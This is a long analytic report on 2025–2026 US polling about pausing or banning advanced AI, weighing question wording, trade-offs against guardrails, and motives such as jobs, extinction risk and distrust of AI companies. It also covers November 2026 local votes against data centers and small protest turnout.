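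Temporary and permanent halts appear equally popular in polls that don't let people choose between them. Data for Progress found 68% support for a proposal that includes a permanent ban on superintelligence. When the Future of Life Institute asked how companies should develop superhuman AI, 64% of adults were against current development, according to Transformer. That total included only 30% who said superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34% who would allow it after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe.

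Fewer people wanted to permanently halt what the institute called expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. According to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 17% said it should never be developed, and 40% wanted development halted until it was proven controllable and safe. The Sanders–Casar bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that only matches humans across a broad range of tasks. If voters understood that, support for the permanent part of the bill might be closer to 17% than to 30%.

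Support for a halt can depend even more on what it covers than on how long it lasts. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Since 66% of the same voters chose guardrails over a ban, at least 48% took both positions (82 + 66 − 100). Both positions would be consistent for a voter who thought that companies should be free to improve on today's models as long as they stopped short of AI that outsmarts people, or that guardrails would provide the necessary control.

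### "Not sure" and firm support

Support was almost the same in the February poll (69%) and the September Data for Progress poll (68%), but a far smaller share of respondents was undecided in September. In February, 24% were not sure whether superintelligence should be prohibited until it was safe and popular, and 9% were opposed. In September, about 7% were undecided and 25% were opposed.

One explanation is that uncertain people tend to oppose a halt when a pollster doesn't make it easy to say "not sure". Similarly, people without firm views on AI and jobs mostly avoided the pessimistic answer when they had to choose. Another explanation is that people are more likely to oppose a bill in Congress that includes a permanent ban than an abstract principle. The two polls aren't enough to separate these explanations, but both explanations suggest that the very low opposition in February was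 partly due to the question itself.

Respondents in YouGov (2026) were more often unsure about a particular AI policy than about regulation in general. In the poll of 1,099 adult citizens, conducted from March 31 to April 2, 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 11% were unsure, but 30% were unsure about the federal government blocking state AI laws. A pause on AI development is at least as unfamiliar as that policy, so when a poll finds only 7% undecided, many of the opinions it records may be guesses.

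How strongly respondents agree is a better guide to settled support than how many agree. In Verasight's poll, 36% "strongly" favored the pause and 31% "somewhat" favored it. In February, 45% strongly agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until the conditions were met, and 24% somewhat agreed. Strong support was below half in both polls but much higher than strong opposition, which was 5% and 2% respectively.

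### China and the cost of a halt

The published questions in the table mention neither competition with China nor any economic cost. The AI Policy Institute says it paired most of its policy options with the strongest objections to them, but its description of the ban includes no objection. Respondents could therefore support these halts without considering what the country might give up.

Questions about related policies suggest how answers might change if pollsters mentioned the drawbacks. America's New Majority Project ran a poll sometime after the White House published its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and concluded that the threat of China leading in AI can reduce support for restrictions. Even so, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats.

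In the Fox News poll that Balara reported, only two in ten voters chose to advance AI rapidly, even though that option mentioned staying ahead of countries like China. The AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, which TIME covered, found similar skepticism, but its question defined the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. That wording gave people a national-security reason to choose caution, so the poll wasn't much of a test of whether fear of China weakens support for caution.

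In 2025, Gallup offered respondents two options and stated the drawback of each. 80% would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred faster development even if it meant sacrificing rules. Large majorities of both parties chose the rules. Slower development evidently puts few people off safety rules, but a halt would have greater drawbacks.

The AI Policy Institute's June poll tested support harder, though it also didn't ask about a ban. It asked voters about working with other countries on shared AI safety standards and told them that opponents feared "adversaries like China" would carry on without restrictions. Support was 55% and opposition 26%. Other proposals presented with arguments from both supporters and critics got 59% to 71%, while three statements about controlling AI that came with no counterargument got 82% to 86%.

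The gap between the two groups is a reason to expect that a counterargument would lower support, but it doesn't measure by how much, because the policies differ. Even if mentioning China lowered support for a pause by 10 points, from about 67% to 57%, a majority would still favor it.

In a May 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, and 49% preferred that it act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted independence. A halt that depended on a treaty might therefore reassure people who worry about China but lose the support of some Republicans who dislike international commitments.

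Warnings that a pause would hurt the economy may be less persuasive for AI than for other technologies, because many voters don't expect AI to make the country richer. In a February 2026 Data for Progress poll that Public Citizen cites, 46% thought AI would hurt the economy and 28% thought it would help.

### What wording experiments show

The best way to measure the effect of a question's wording is to randomly assign each respondent to one version of it. The groups should then be alike on average, so any difference beyond chance comes from the wording. Comparing separate polls gives weaker evidence because their dates, samples and other questions also differ.

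The AI Policy Institute says it used random assignment for several topics in its June poll. Across eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI, support ranged from 59% to 78%, but some of those questions proposed different policies. The questions about a ban don't appear to have been part of an experiment. Voters first chose between guardrails and no regulation. If everyone saw the questions in that order, already knowing about guardrails could have lowered support for a ban in the two questions that followed.

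Some poll respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, and this agreement bias is more common among people who know less about the subject. A Pew Research Center comparison on another subject shows how large the effect can be. In it, 55% agreed that military strength is the best way to ensure peace, but only 33% chose that statement when people had to choose between it and one favoring diplomacy.

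Mentioning a policy's drawbacks can have a similar effect. In January 2003, Pew found that 68% of Americans favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule and 25% opposed it, the same percentages that Data for Progress found for the Sanders–Casar proposal. When Pew added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support fell to 43%. A pause on AI has no drawback as vivid as that, so mentioning one would probably lower support by about 25 points at most.

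But a proposal can still win majority support after people hear the arguments against it. In 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland had Americans consider arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that enemies could gain an upper hand, while 74% to 81% found the supporting arguments convincing. In the end, 74% supported the treaty, with no significant difference between the parties. Of the polls here, this is the closest parallel to an AI halt, since it involves a ban, a possible foreign advantage and a fear of losing control. However, the comparison favors a halt, because autonomous weapons have fewer everyday uses than AI in general.

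### The case that majorities want a halt

Pollsters using different methods have repeatedly found about two-thirds of respondents in favor. Verasight recruited partly through random samples of postal addresses, Bryson Gillette used text messages and an online panel, and the AI Policy Institute used volunteers, so their samples are unlikely to share the same flaw. Whenever a question offered no other way to regulate AI, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least 2.7 to 1.

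Respondents in the Future of Life Institute's poll had also thought about the subject for longer than most survey respondents do. They read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI that mentioned both benefits and risks, and rated a list of each. Majorities liked the benefits. For example, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 59% considered competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Since 64% supported an immediate pause, at least 23% of adults wanted one despite accepting the argument about competition (59 + 64 − 100).

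Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how accurately they judged what AI can already do, and those with high scores were more worried. Among them, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. This suggests that support for restrictions doesn't come mainly from people who have never considered the matter.

The February poll is evidence against pure agreement bias, because people read the statements and treated the prohibition as a more serious step. Between 83% and 85% agreed that humans must stay in control of AI and be able to override it, and that powerful systems need a way to be shut down. Only 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until the conditions were met, and the share who weren't sure rose from about 14% to 24%.

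Supporters of a halt can also argue that it should not be compared with guardrails. Voters may prefer guardrails, but in June federal policymakers were still debating whether to make safety reviews compulsory. If Congress passes no guardrails, the choice is between a halt and very little regulation, and when polled on that, voters chose the ban by 63% to 17%.

### The case that people have barely considered it

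The main evidence against firm support for a pause is that support fell 42 points when respondents could choose guardrails instead. People who had decided that AI development must stop would not change their minds so easily. On this reading, respondents like "pause until safe" because it promises safety, and they would choose almost any policy that did.

Some respondents supported policies that can't coexist. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach among people with low knowledge scores, yet 39% of the same group supported unrestricted development. Among people who work in AI, slow, heavily regulated development had the most support, but 52% also supported unrestricted development. The poll asked about each approach separately, so respondents could approve of all of them.

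The pause also had its highest ranking, second, among people who had never used AI tools or had used them only once or twice, and among those who said they knew nothing about the technology. Among adults as a whole, it ranked below heavy regulation, rules like those for pharmaceuticals, and even rules like those for software. Well-informed people were more alarmed by AI's risks, but they tended to prefer regulation to a pause.

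Few voters had much reason to form a position. The Argument, a politics magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026. About a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Opinions on issues people rarely think about can change once a campaign begins, and opponents of the Sanders–Casar bill had little time to make their case before Data for Progress published its poll.

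The polls are good evidence that most Americans would prefer even a temporary ban to unregulated AI development, but poor evidence that most would choose a ban over strict safety rules. The direct comparison suggests that most would not. People often hold stable views on issues they seldom rank first, so the 6% in The Argument's poll doesn't make their answers meaningless. It does mean that support could fall, or rise after an accident, more easily than it could on a subject such as abortion.

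### How much support each kind of halt has

Support varies across these proposals. The lower figures below come from questions that offered an alternative, and most of the higher ones come from yes-or-no questions.

| Kind of halt | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping AI development, with no condition for restarting | Unknown | At most 27%, with slowing down as an alternative |
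| Temporary halt to more powerful AI until it is proven safe | 21%, with guardrails as the alternative | 64% |
| Temporary halt until rules are in place | Not tested against an alternative | 67%, or 68% when combined with a superintelligence ban |
| Superintelligence ban, permanent | 30%, with a conditional ban as an alternative | 68%, as part of the Sanders–Casar proposal |
| No superintelligence until it is safe and controllable | 64% | 82% |

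Support is strongest for keeping companies from building superintelligence before they can control it. Even the lowest figure is a clear majority, and it comes from a question that let people say they wanted development to continue. But this would still let companies improve AI short of superintelligence, which respondents may have thought was far away.

The protesters' freeze belongs in the third row, where the evidence is thinnest. About two-thirds of Americans accept a pause until rules are in place when a pollster proposes one. None of the polls in the table asked voters to choose between that pause and introducing the same rules without stopping development first. If one did, support for the pause would probably be well below 67%, since most voters preferred guardrails to a ban in June. It would probably be above 21%, because a freeze that ends when the rules arrive is a smaller step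 than a ban that lasts until scientists have proved AI safe.

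## Why people favor a halt: jobs, safety and distrust of companies

Fear of job losses may be one reason Americans want to halt or restrict AI, but polls from 2026 don't show that it is the main one. People who are very worried about jobs are more pessimistic about AI. But Americans expect AI to harm privacy more than jobs, most see at least a moderate risk to humanity, and about three-quarters have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. None of these polls asked supporters of a halt for their main reason.

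### Job worry and pessimism

In the Economist/YouGov poll of May 9–11, YouGov asked 1,549 adult citizens how worried they were about AI replacing jobs they and their families depend on. The next question was whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society.

| Worry about the household's jobs | Share of adults | Pessimistic about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 25% | 74% |
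| Somewhat or slightly worried | 51% | 48% |
| Not worried at all | 24% | 35% |
| All adults | 100% | 51% |

The 74% figure applies only to the quarter of adults who were very worried about jobs. The margins of error for the top and bottom groups are about ±7 points, so chance can't explain the 39-point gap between them.

The gap doesn't show that worry about jobs causes pessimism about AI. Someone who already expects AI to be bad for society may conclude that it will also take her husband's job. A generally gloomy outlook could also explain both answers, and 62% of respondents thought the country was on the wrong track. The order of the questions may have strengthened the link, since respondents rated AI's long-term impact just after being asked about job losses.

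Pessimism was also linked to doubts about who would gain from AI. YouGov reported that 69% of people who thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains for everyone were pessimistic. A retired person with no job to lose could easily share those doubts.

Worry about jobs explains only part of the pessimism, even if it is a cause. If everyone were as pessimistic as the people with no job worries, the national share of pessimists would fall from 51% to 35%. Nearly two-thirds of the pessimists were not "very worried" about jobs.

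The level of pessimism a survey records also depends on the answers it offers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can, though negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five. YouGov offered "not sure" but no middle answer, so its 51% might have been lower if it had included one.

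### Job worry and demand for regulation

If people wanted AI restricted mainly because they feared for their own jobs, the groups most worried about jobs should generally want the most regulation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the topline of two surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, allows a rough check. In February and March, the center asked 1,330 adults from a probability panel about job worries and regulation.

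| Group | Worried about losing their job or hours to AI | Government has done too little to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 70% |
| 30–49 | 44% | 57% |
| 50–64 | 28% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 8% | 73% |
| Democrats | 35% | 77% |
| Republicans | 21% | 53% |

Across age groups, support for regulation was nearly the opposite of what job worries would predict. People aged 30 to 49 worried most about their jobs and were the least likely to want more regulation. Among people aged 65 and over, 73% weren't working and few feared for their own jobs, but they were the most likely to say the government had done too little. Some may have been thinking of their children's jobs.

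This evidence weakened over the summer. When the center repeated the regulation question in June and July, the gap between those two age groups had shrunk from 16 points to 6, which could be chance. It didn't repeat the question about job worry.

In Annenberg's survey, the party more worried about jobs also wanted more regulation, but a March poll by Quinnipiac University did not find this pattern. Employed Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned about their own jobs, yet 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, a gap that worry about one's own job can't explain.

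Comparisons between age groups can mislead, because within each group the people most worried about jobs could still be the ones who most want regulation. Wanting more regulation is also a much milder position than wanting a halt.

### Jobs compared with other harms

Annenberg also asked what effect AI would have in 13 areas over the next ten years. The last column is the share expecting a positive effect minus the share expecting a negative one.

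| Area | Survey (2026) | Positive | Negative | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | June–July | 6% | 69% | −63 |
| Children's safety online | June–July | 11% | 61% | −50 |
| Employment and jobs | June–July | 12% | 58% | −46 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | June–July | 12% | 51% | −39 |
| US competition with China | February–March | 5% | 43% | −38 |
| Environment | June–July | 15% | 48% | −33 |
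| Mental health | February–March | 17% | 48% | −31 |
| Household utility costs | February–March | 14% | 38% | −24 |
| Creative arts | February–March | 22% | 43% | −21 |
| The economy | February–March | 19% | 38% | −19 |
| Education and skills | June–July | 29% | 40% | −11 |
| Government services | February–March | 24% | 31% | −7 |
| Medical research | February–March | 57% | 16% | +41 |

The ratings in the table come from two surveys, so they don't form a single ranking, but the three worst-rated areas were all in the summer survey and can be compared directly. Privacy was rated worse than jobs in both parties and every age group, although the difference was only 3 points among people under 30. The overall gap was wider for "very negative" answers, with 45% expecting that effect on privacy and 32% on jobs.

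Fox News found the same order in April with a different question. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that 63% of registered voters thought AI hurts privacy and 13% thought it helps, a net rating of −50. The net rating for job creation was −35.

Job expectations also do little to explain why some people have a worse overall view of AI than others. In the summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet nearly equal shares of the two groups, 58% and 57%, expected it to harm jobs. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the link between use and outlook holds after accounting for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion.

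These ratings measure how much harm people expect, not how much they care about it.

One poll did ask people for their top concern, and job loss didn't come first there either. RealClearPolling reported in February that 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job loss. Two of those three answers are about electricity, so the poll may have focused on data centers and left out other worries, such as losing control of AI.

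### Danger to humanity: possible or likely

Two polls in September found that most Americans saw some danger to human survival from AI. The first, conducted for Politico, is almost certainly the source for Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The article appeared the day Politico released the poll, and its 63% figure matches the combined percentages for three of the poll's answers.

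The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15, according to *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

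The reported margin of error, ±2.2 points, makes no visible allowance for weighting, so the true margin is probably somewhat wider.

Headline writers chose the words "fear" and "terrified." People who see a moderate risk may not be afraid, and the total falls from 63% to 37% without the "moderate" answers. Even "almost certain" is ambiguous, because someone could be almost certain that AI has the power to destroy humanity and still think it never will.

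For the second poll, Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults in September. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, October 2, 2026). As with losing a job, people can be somewhat concerned about this even if they think it is highly unlikely.

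Far fewer people call extinction likely. In The Argument's poll of registered voters, 27% did (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll (2026) | View | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico/Public First, September | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
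| Politico/Public First, September | A significant risk or almost certain | 37% |
| The Argument, May–June | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Wording probably explains much of the difference between the June and September polls, since counting only the stronger answers in the Politico poll lowers the share by 26 points. Opinion may also have shifted between the two polls. Landymore reports that in September an Anthropic researcher quit and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown days later.

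In Politico's poll, 48% of adults said AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits. Since 63% saw a moderate or greater risk, at least 15% saw such a risk but didn't choose the pause.

People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 were more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk (70% compared with 60%) and to want a pause (58% compared with 44%). This is weak evidence that belief in the danger leads people to support a pause, because Harris and Trump voters differ in so many other ways.

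Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The freeze that protesters want would leave existing AI in use, so it would do little to stop misuse of today's models, but it could prevent misuse of more powerful ones.

### Trust in companies and government

In a March Quinnipiac poll, only 5% of American adults said AI development was being led by people or organizations that represented their interests. Another 47% said it wasn't, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say.

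Learning more about AI doesn't seem to reassure people. Of those who said they knew a great deal about it, 64% felt unrepresented, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Most of those who knew hardly anything said they didn't know enough to answer.

In September, 74% of respondents told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. The 74% is 27 points higher than the March figure for distrust, but the two aren't directly comparable because the questions were different and the March one made it easy for uncertain people to avoid taking a position.

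People also distrust companies that only use AI. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among people under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Overall trust was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024, so growing distrust of business can't explain the strong support for a pause that polls already found in 2023.

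People can distrust AI companies and still think their warnings are sincere. About half of the adults in Politico's poll thought AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

Many people were dissatisfied with the government too. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% said it wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier, though the rise could be due to chance. Reuters/Ipsos found in October that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that 33% of the 1,000 registered voters in an NBC News poll thought both parties were inadequate on AI policy.

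AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that 62% of likely voters preferred government-led safety standards, while 24% preferred company-led ones.

Distrust of government could raise or lower support for a freeze. A person who expects Congress to do nothing might want development to stop until it acts. Another might doubt that the government could enforce a freeze, or worry about giving it the power to try.

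### The main reason is still untested

All of these attitudes are much more common than support for stopping AI when slowing it down is an option. Quinnipiac's September poll listed four options for what AI companies should do. In that poll, 30% of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated and 47% wanted them to slow down, which together make up the 77% in news reports. The poll also found that 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders. Therefore, most people who were concerned about survival (at least 43% of all adults) didn't choose to stop, and neither did most people who distrusted AI leaders (at least 44% of all adults).

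The Future of Life Institute came closest to asking for reasons in its 2025 survey. Majorities called particular risks good reasons not to develop advanced AI, but respondents could call every reason good, so the answers don't show which mattered most to people who supported a pause.

The reasons also overlap. When CBS News asked in its May poll why AI companies encourage people to use AI, some respondents thought one reason was to replace human workers. For people who believe that, fear for jobs and distrust of companies are much the same concern.

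Changes over time don't identify the main reason either. From 2023 to 2026, support for a pause barely changed while expectations of job losses rose, which is weak evidence against jobs as the main driver. But fear of extinction also grew, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals after 2023 and barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%).

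Pollsters could learn more about why people favor a halt by asking supporters to pick one main reason. They could also measure job worry, perceived danger and distrust in the same people, then estimate how well each predicts support when the others are held constant. Neither method would prove that these concerns cause support, since people may adopt reasons to fit a position they already hold. An experiment would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about job losses, loss of control or corporate misconduct, then ask whether they support a halt. The results would show which argument persuades people, though not necessarily why existing supporters came to favor a halt.

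## What people did: data-center votes, protest turnout and election priorities

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Two weeks earlier, the walkout for a freeze on AI had drawn only about two dozen people to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. The votes show widespread opposition to data centers, but they are weak evidence of support for halting AI, because the complaints were mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and land. In polls before the midterms, few voters ranked AI among their top issues. None of the likely Democratic presidential candidates Axios questioned endorsed a halt.

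### The poll published the day after the walkout

ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13 and published the results on October 21. The interviews ended a week before the walkout, so the protests can't have influenced the answers. Ipsos used a probability panel, and the margin of error was ±2 points. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 57% of adults thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. 17% called it "extremely bad" and 2% called it "extremely good".

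Almost everyone answered "good" or "bad", so the poll apparently offered no middle option. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey did offer one when it asked about AI's impact on the country over ten years. In response, 39% expected a negative impact, 18% a positive one, and 35% an equal mix. The 57% therefore probably includes many people with mixed feelings.

People rated AI better for themselves than for society, a gap similar to the one between their forecasts for their own jobs and for the country's. Half said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. Republicans were almost evenly divided on AI's effect on society (51% good, 47% bad), while 63% of Democrats called it bad. Among adults under 30, 65% called it bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over.

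Ipsos also asked about particular dangers.

| Possible result of AI's growth | Share seeing a "high risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

News coverage that week reported the 65% as "more than six in ten". Job losses ranked second here, behind hacking, and third in Annenberg's summer ratings, behind privacy and children's safety online. Only 13% saw a big chance of AI creating many new jobs, and 52% saw little or no chance. Even so, some people who saw a high risk to many jobs must also have seen at least some chance of AI creating many others.

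### Polls on data centers

The same poll found stronger opposition to data centers than to AI. According to WOND Radio's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), a longer version of the ABC story, 66% opposed building new data centers in the United States and 72% opposed one in their own community. Majorities of Democrats (81%), independents (76%) and Republicans (58%) opposed a local one. Opposition was higher in rural areas (78%), where companies are more likely to build, than in cities (69%).

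Other pollsters got lower figures earlier in the year. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026) cited an Economist/YouGov poll in which 60% opposed a local data center and 24% supported one. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* reported 63% opposition among voters, up 21 points since Emerson last asked. Fox News found 70% opposition, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*.

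| Poll (2026) | Oppose a local data center | Support one |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | 49% | 21% |
| Economist/YouGov, by mid-June | 60% | 24% |
| Annenberg, June 16–July 19 | 61% | 14% |
| Emerson, before the midterms | 63% | 27% |
| Fox News, before the midterms | 70% | At most 30% |
| Gallup | 71% | At most 29% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 9–13 | 72% | At most 28% |

Annenberg let respondents say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and 25% did so in the summer. That option probably accounts for much of the 11-point gap between Annenberg's summer result and Ipsos's. Among respondents who took a side, 81% were opposed in Annenberg's summer survey, compared with about 70% in Emerson's.

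A Politico/Public First poll, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, differs greatly from the others. In it, 53% of Harris voters and only 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home. A neutral answer option or an earlier date could explain why its results differ.

In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in about four months, the largest change on any AI question. Respondents' views of AI's overall impact and of AI regulation barely moved over the same months, so growing dislike of AI doesn't seem to explain why people turned against local data centers in the first half of 2026.

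### The votes of November 3

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026) reports that the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia also counted 41 and found that voters sided against data centers in 40 of them.

Other totals differ, but in all of them the industry won almost nowhere. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives 45 measures, a figure from a tracker run by the firm Redbud Consulting. Redbud's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts zoning referendums, agreements with developers and advisory questions as well as bans, and which of these to include is a matter of judgment. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) mentions 13 states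 rather than 10, probably because Ruddock included votes from earlier in the year.

Ohio held about half of the votes, with 21 measures in 18 communities. The vote shares below come mainly from The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*, along with Ruddock's and Greenwood's articles.

| Place | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perry, Ohio | Make data centers that accept tax incentives take out a bond to back their promises of local tax revenue | More than 87% in favor |
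| Wilmington, Ohio | Rezone four parcels to allow data centers | About 80% against each |
| Sunbury, Ohio | Ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts | More than 70% in favor |
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban data centers within city limits | 2 to 1 in favor |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Require independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects | 76% against |

Piqua's voters also recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a data center for Meta.

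Across all the measures, 77% of voters rejected data-center development (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). That is about in line with the polls, in which roughly 70% to 80% of respondents who took a side were opposed. This comparison leaves out respondents who answered "neither" because voters don't have that option.

But the towns that voted weren't typical. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and people rarely gather signatures unless a project threatens them and they think they can win. In Janesville, Wisconsin, opponents of a proposed $8 billion data center collected 3,927 valid signatures, 12 more than they needed, according to Ballotpedia's *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative requiring approval* (2026). The ballot results alone would be a poor guide to national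 opinion, but national polls are consistent with them.

Harwood, the exception, has about 940 residents, and its measure failed by 325 votes to 105. News outlets called this a vote in favor of data centers, though the measure would not have affected the one already under construction. Mayor Blake Hankey said the measure could have affected other kinds of businesses and would have been a financial burden for so small a city. A resident could therefore dislike data centers and still vote no because of the cost. Supporters blamed the defeat on a campaign against the measure, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

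### Why the votes are weak evidence about a halt

The November votes were about what could be built on particular sites. According to the City of Boulder City's *Current Ballot Questions* (2026), voters in that Nevada city were asked whether data centers should be "an approved land use" in a particular valley. The question didn't mention AI, and voters said no. Janesville's measure requires voter approval for any project above $450 million at one former industrial site, whether it is a data center or a car factory.

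Reporters and organizers also described mostly local motives. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity demand, land and the noise of cooling systems and generators. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and local control. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers "almost every time". Harwood residents learned of their data center about three weeks before construction began, and the leader of the local campaign worried about noise near an elementary school.

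A person with any of these complaints may still be happy for AI development to continue, and Annenberg's survey is the best evidence that many are. People who used AI many times a month or almost every day were much more hopeful about its effect on the country than people who hadn't used it at all, but they opposed a local data center at nearly the same rate (60% compared with 64%). In the ABC poll, 72% opposed a local data center and 57% called AI bad for society, so at least 15% of adults opposed a local data center without calling AI bad for society.

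The policies would also have different effects. Local bans leave companies free to train AI elsewhere, and a freeze might let them build more data centers for the AI they already have. Data centers also support ordinary internet services such as streaming video. Local bans could slow AI if enough places adopted them to create a shortage of computing power, but 41 measures, some of them advisory, are far too few to do that.

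One good argument that the votes reflect feelings about AI comes from the ABC poll, in which opposition to building data centers nationally was only 6 points lower than opposition to building them locally. The gap should be much larger if people objected only to living beside a data center. Some opponents may see data centers as the only part of the AI industry they can vote on. The two causes also overlap among activists, some of whom carried signs about data centers at the San Francisco rally.

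Much of the national opposition to data centers could come from concern about electricity prices rather than objections to AI, because even a distant data center can raise prices on a shared grid. In a Morning Consult poll that RealClearPolling cited in June, 45% said the country should stop building data centers to reduce electricity demand, while 38% preferred to keep building and increase the power supply. This suggests that some opponents would accept data centers if there were enough electricity. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans had also become more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the past year.

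### State moratoriums on data centers

Several states considered statewide limits on data centers. Axios reported that New York passed a one-year moratorium on the largest ones, and Annenberg mentions that both New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones. Maine's legislators also considered a moratorium, but the state apparently had none in force when it voted in November, since its incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, was still calling for a pause. Three Maine communities approved six-month moratoriums on election day.

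Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wanted a statewide pause too. *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the state's total before the election results came in. The campaign group Conserve Ohio urged legislators there to pass a 12-month moratorium by the end of the year, and was trying to put a constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot that would ban data centers above 25 megawatts. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, which Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. This is another 71% figure, separate from the share of Americans who expect AI to cause job losses.

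### Small crowds and large majorities

KQED counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office on October 20 in San Francisco, where much of the AI industry is based. The other reported count, dozens at SUNY Purchase, was similar. Two sites are too few to estimate a national total, and some other rallies may have been much larger. If all 50 places drew 100 people each, about four times the San Francisco count, the total would be 5,000, or roughly one American adult in 54,000.

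In Politico's September poll, 48% of adults, equivalent to about 130 million people, wanted AI companies to pause development. Far fewer joined the walkout, but almost any cause has many more supporters than protesters. Answering a poll takes a few minutes, whereas joining a walkout on a Tuesday means missing work or class. Irreplaceable was also only about two months old, so many people who would have come may not have heard about the event.

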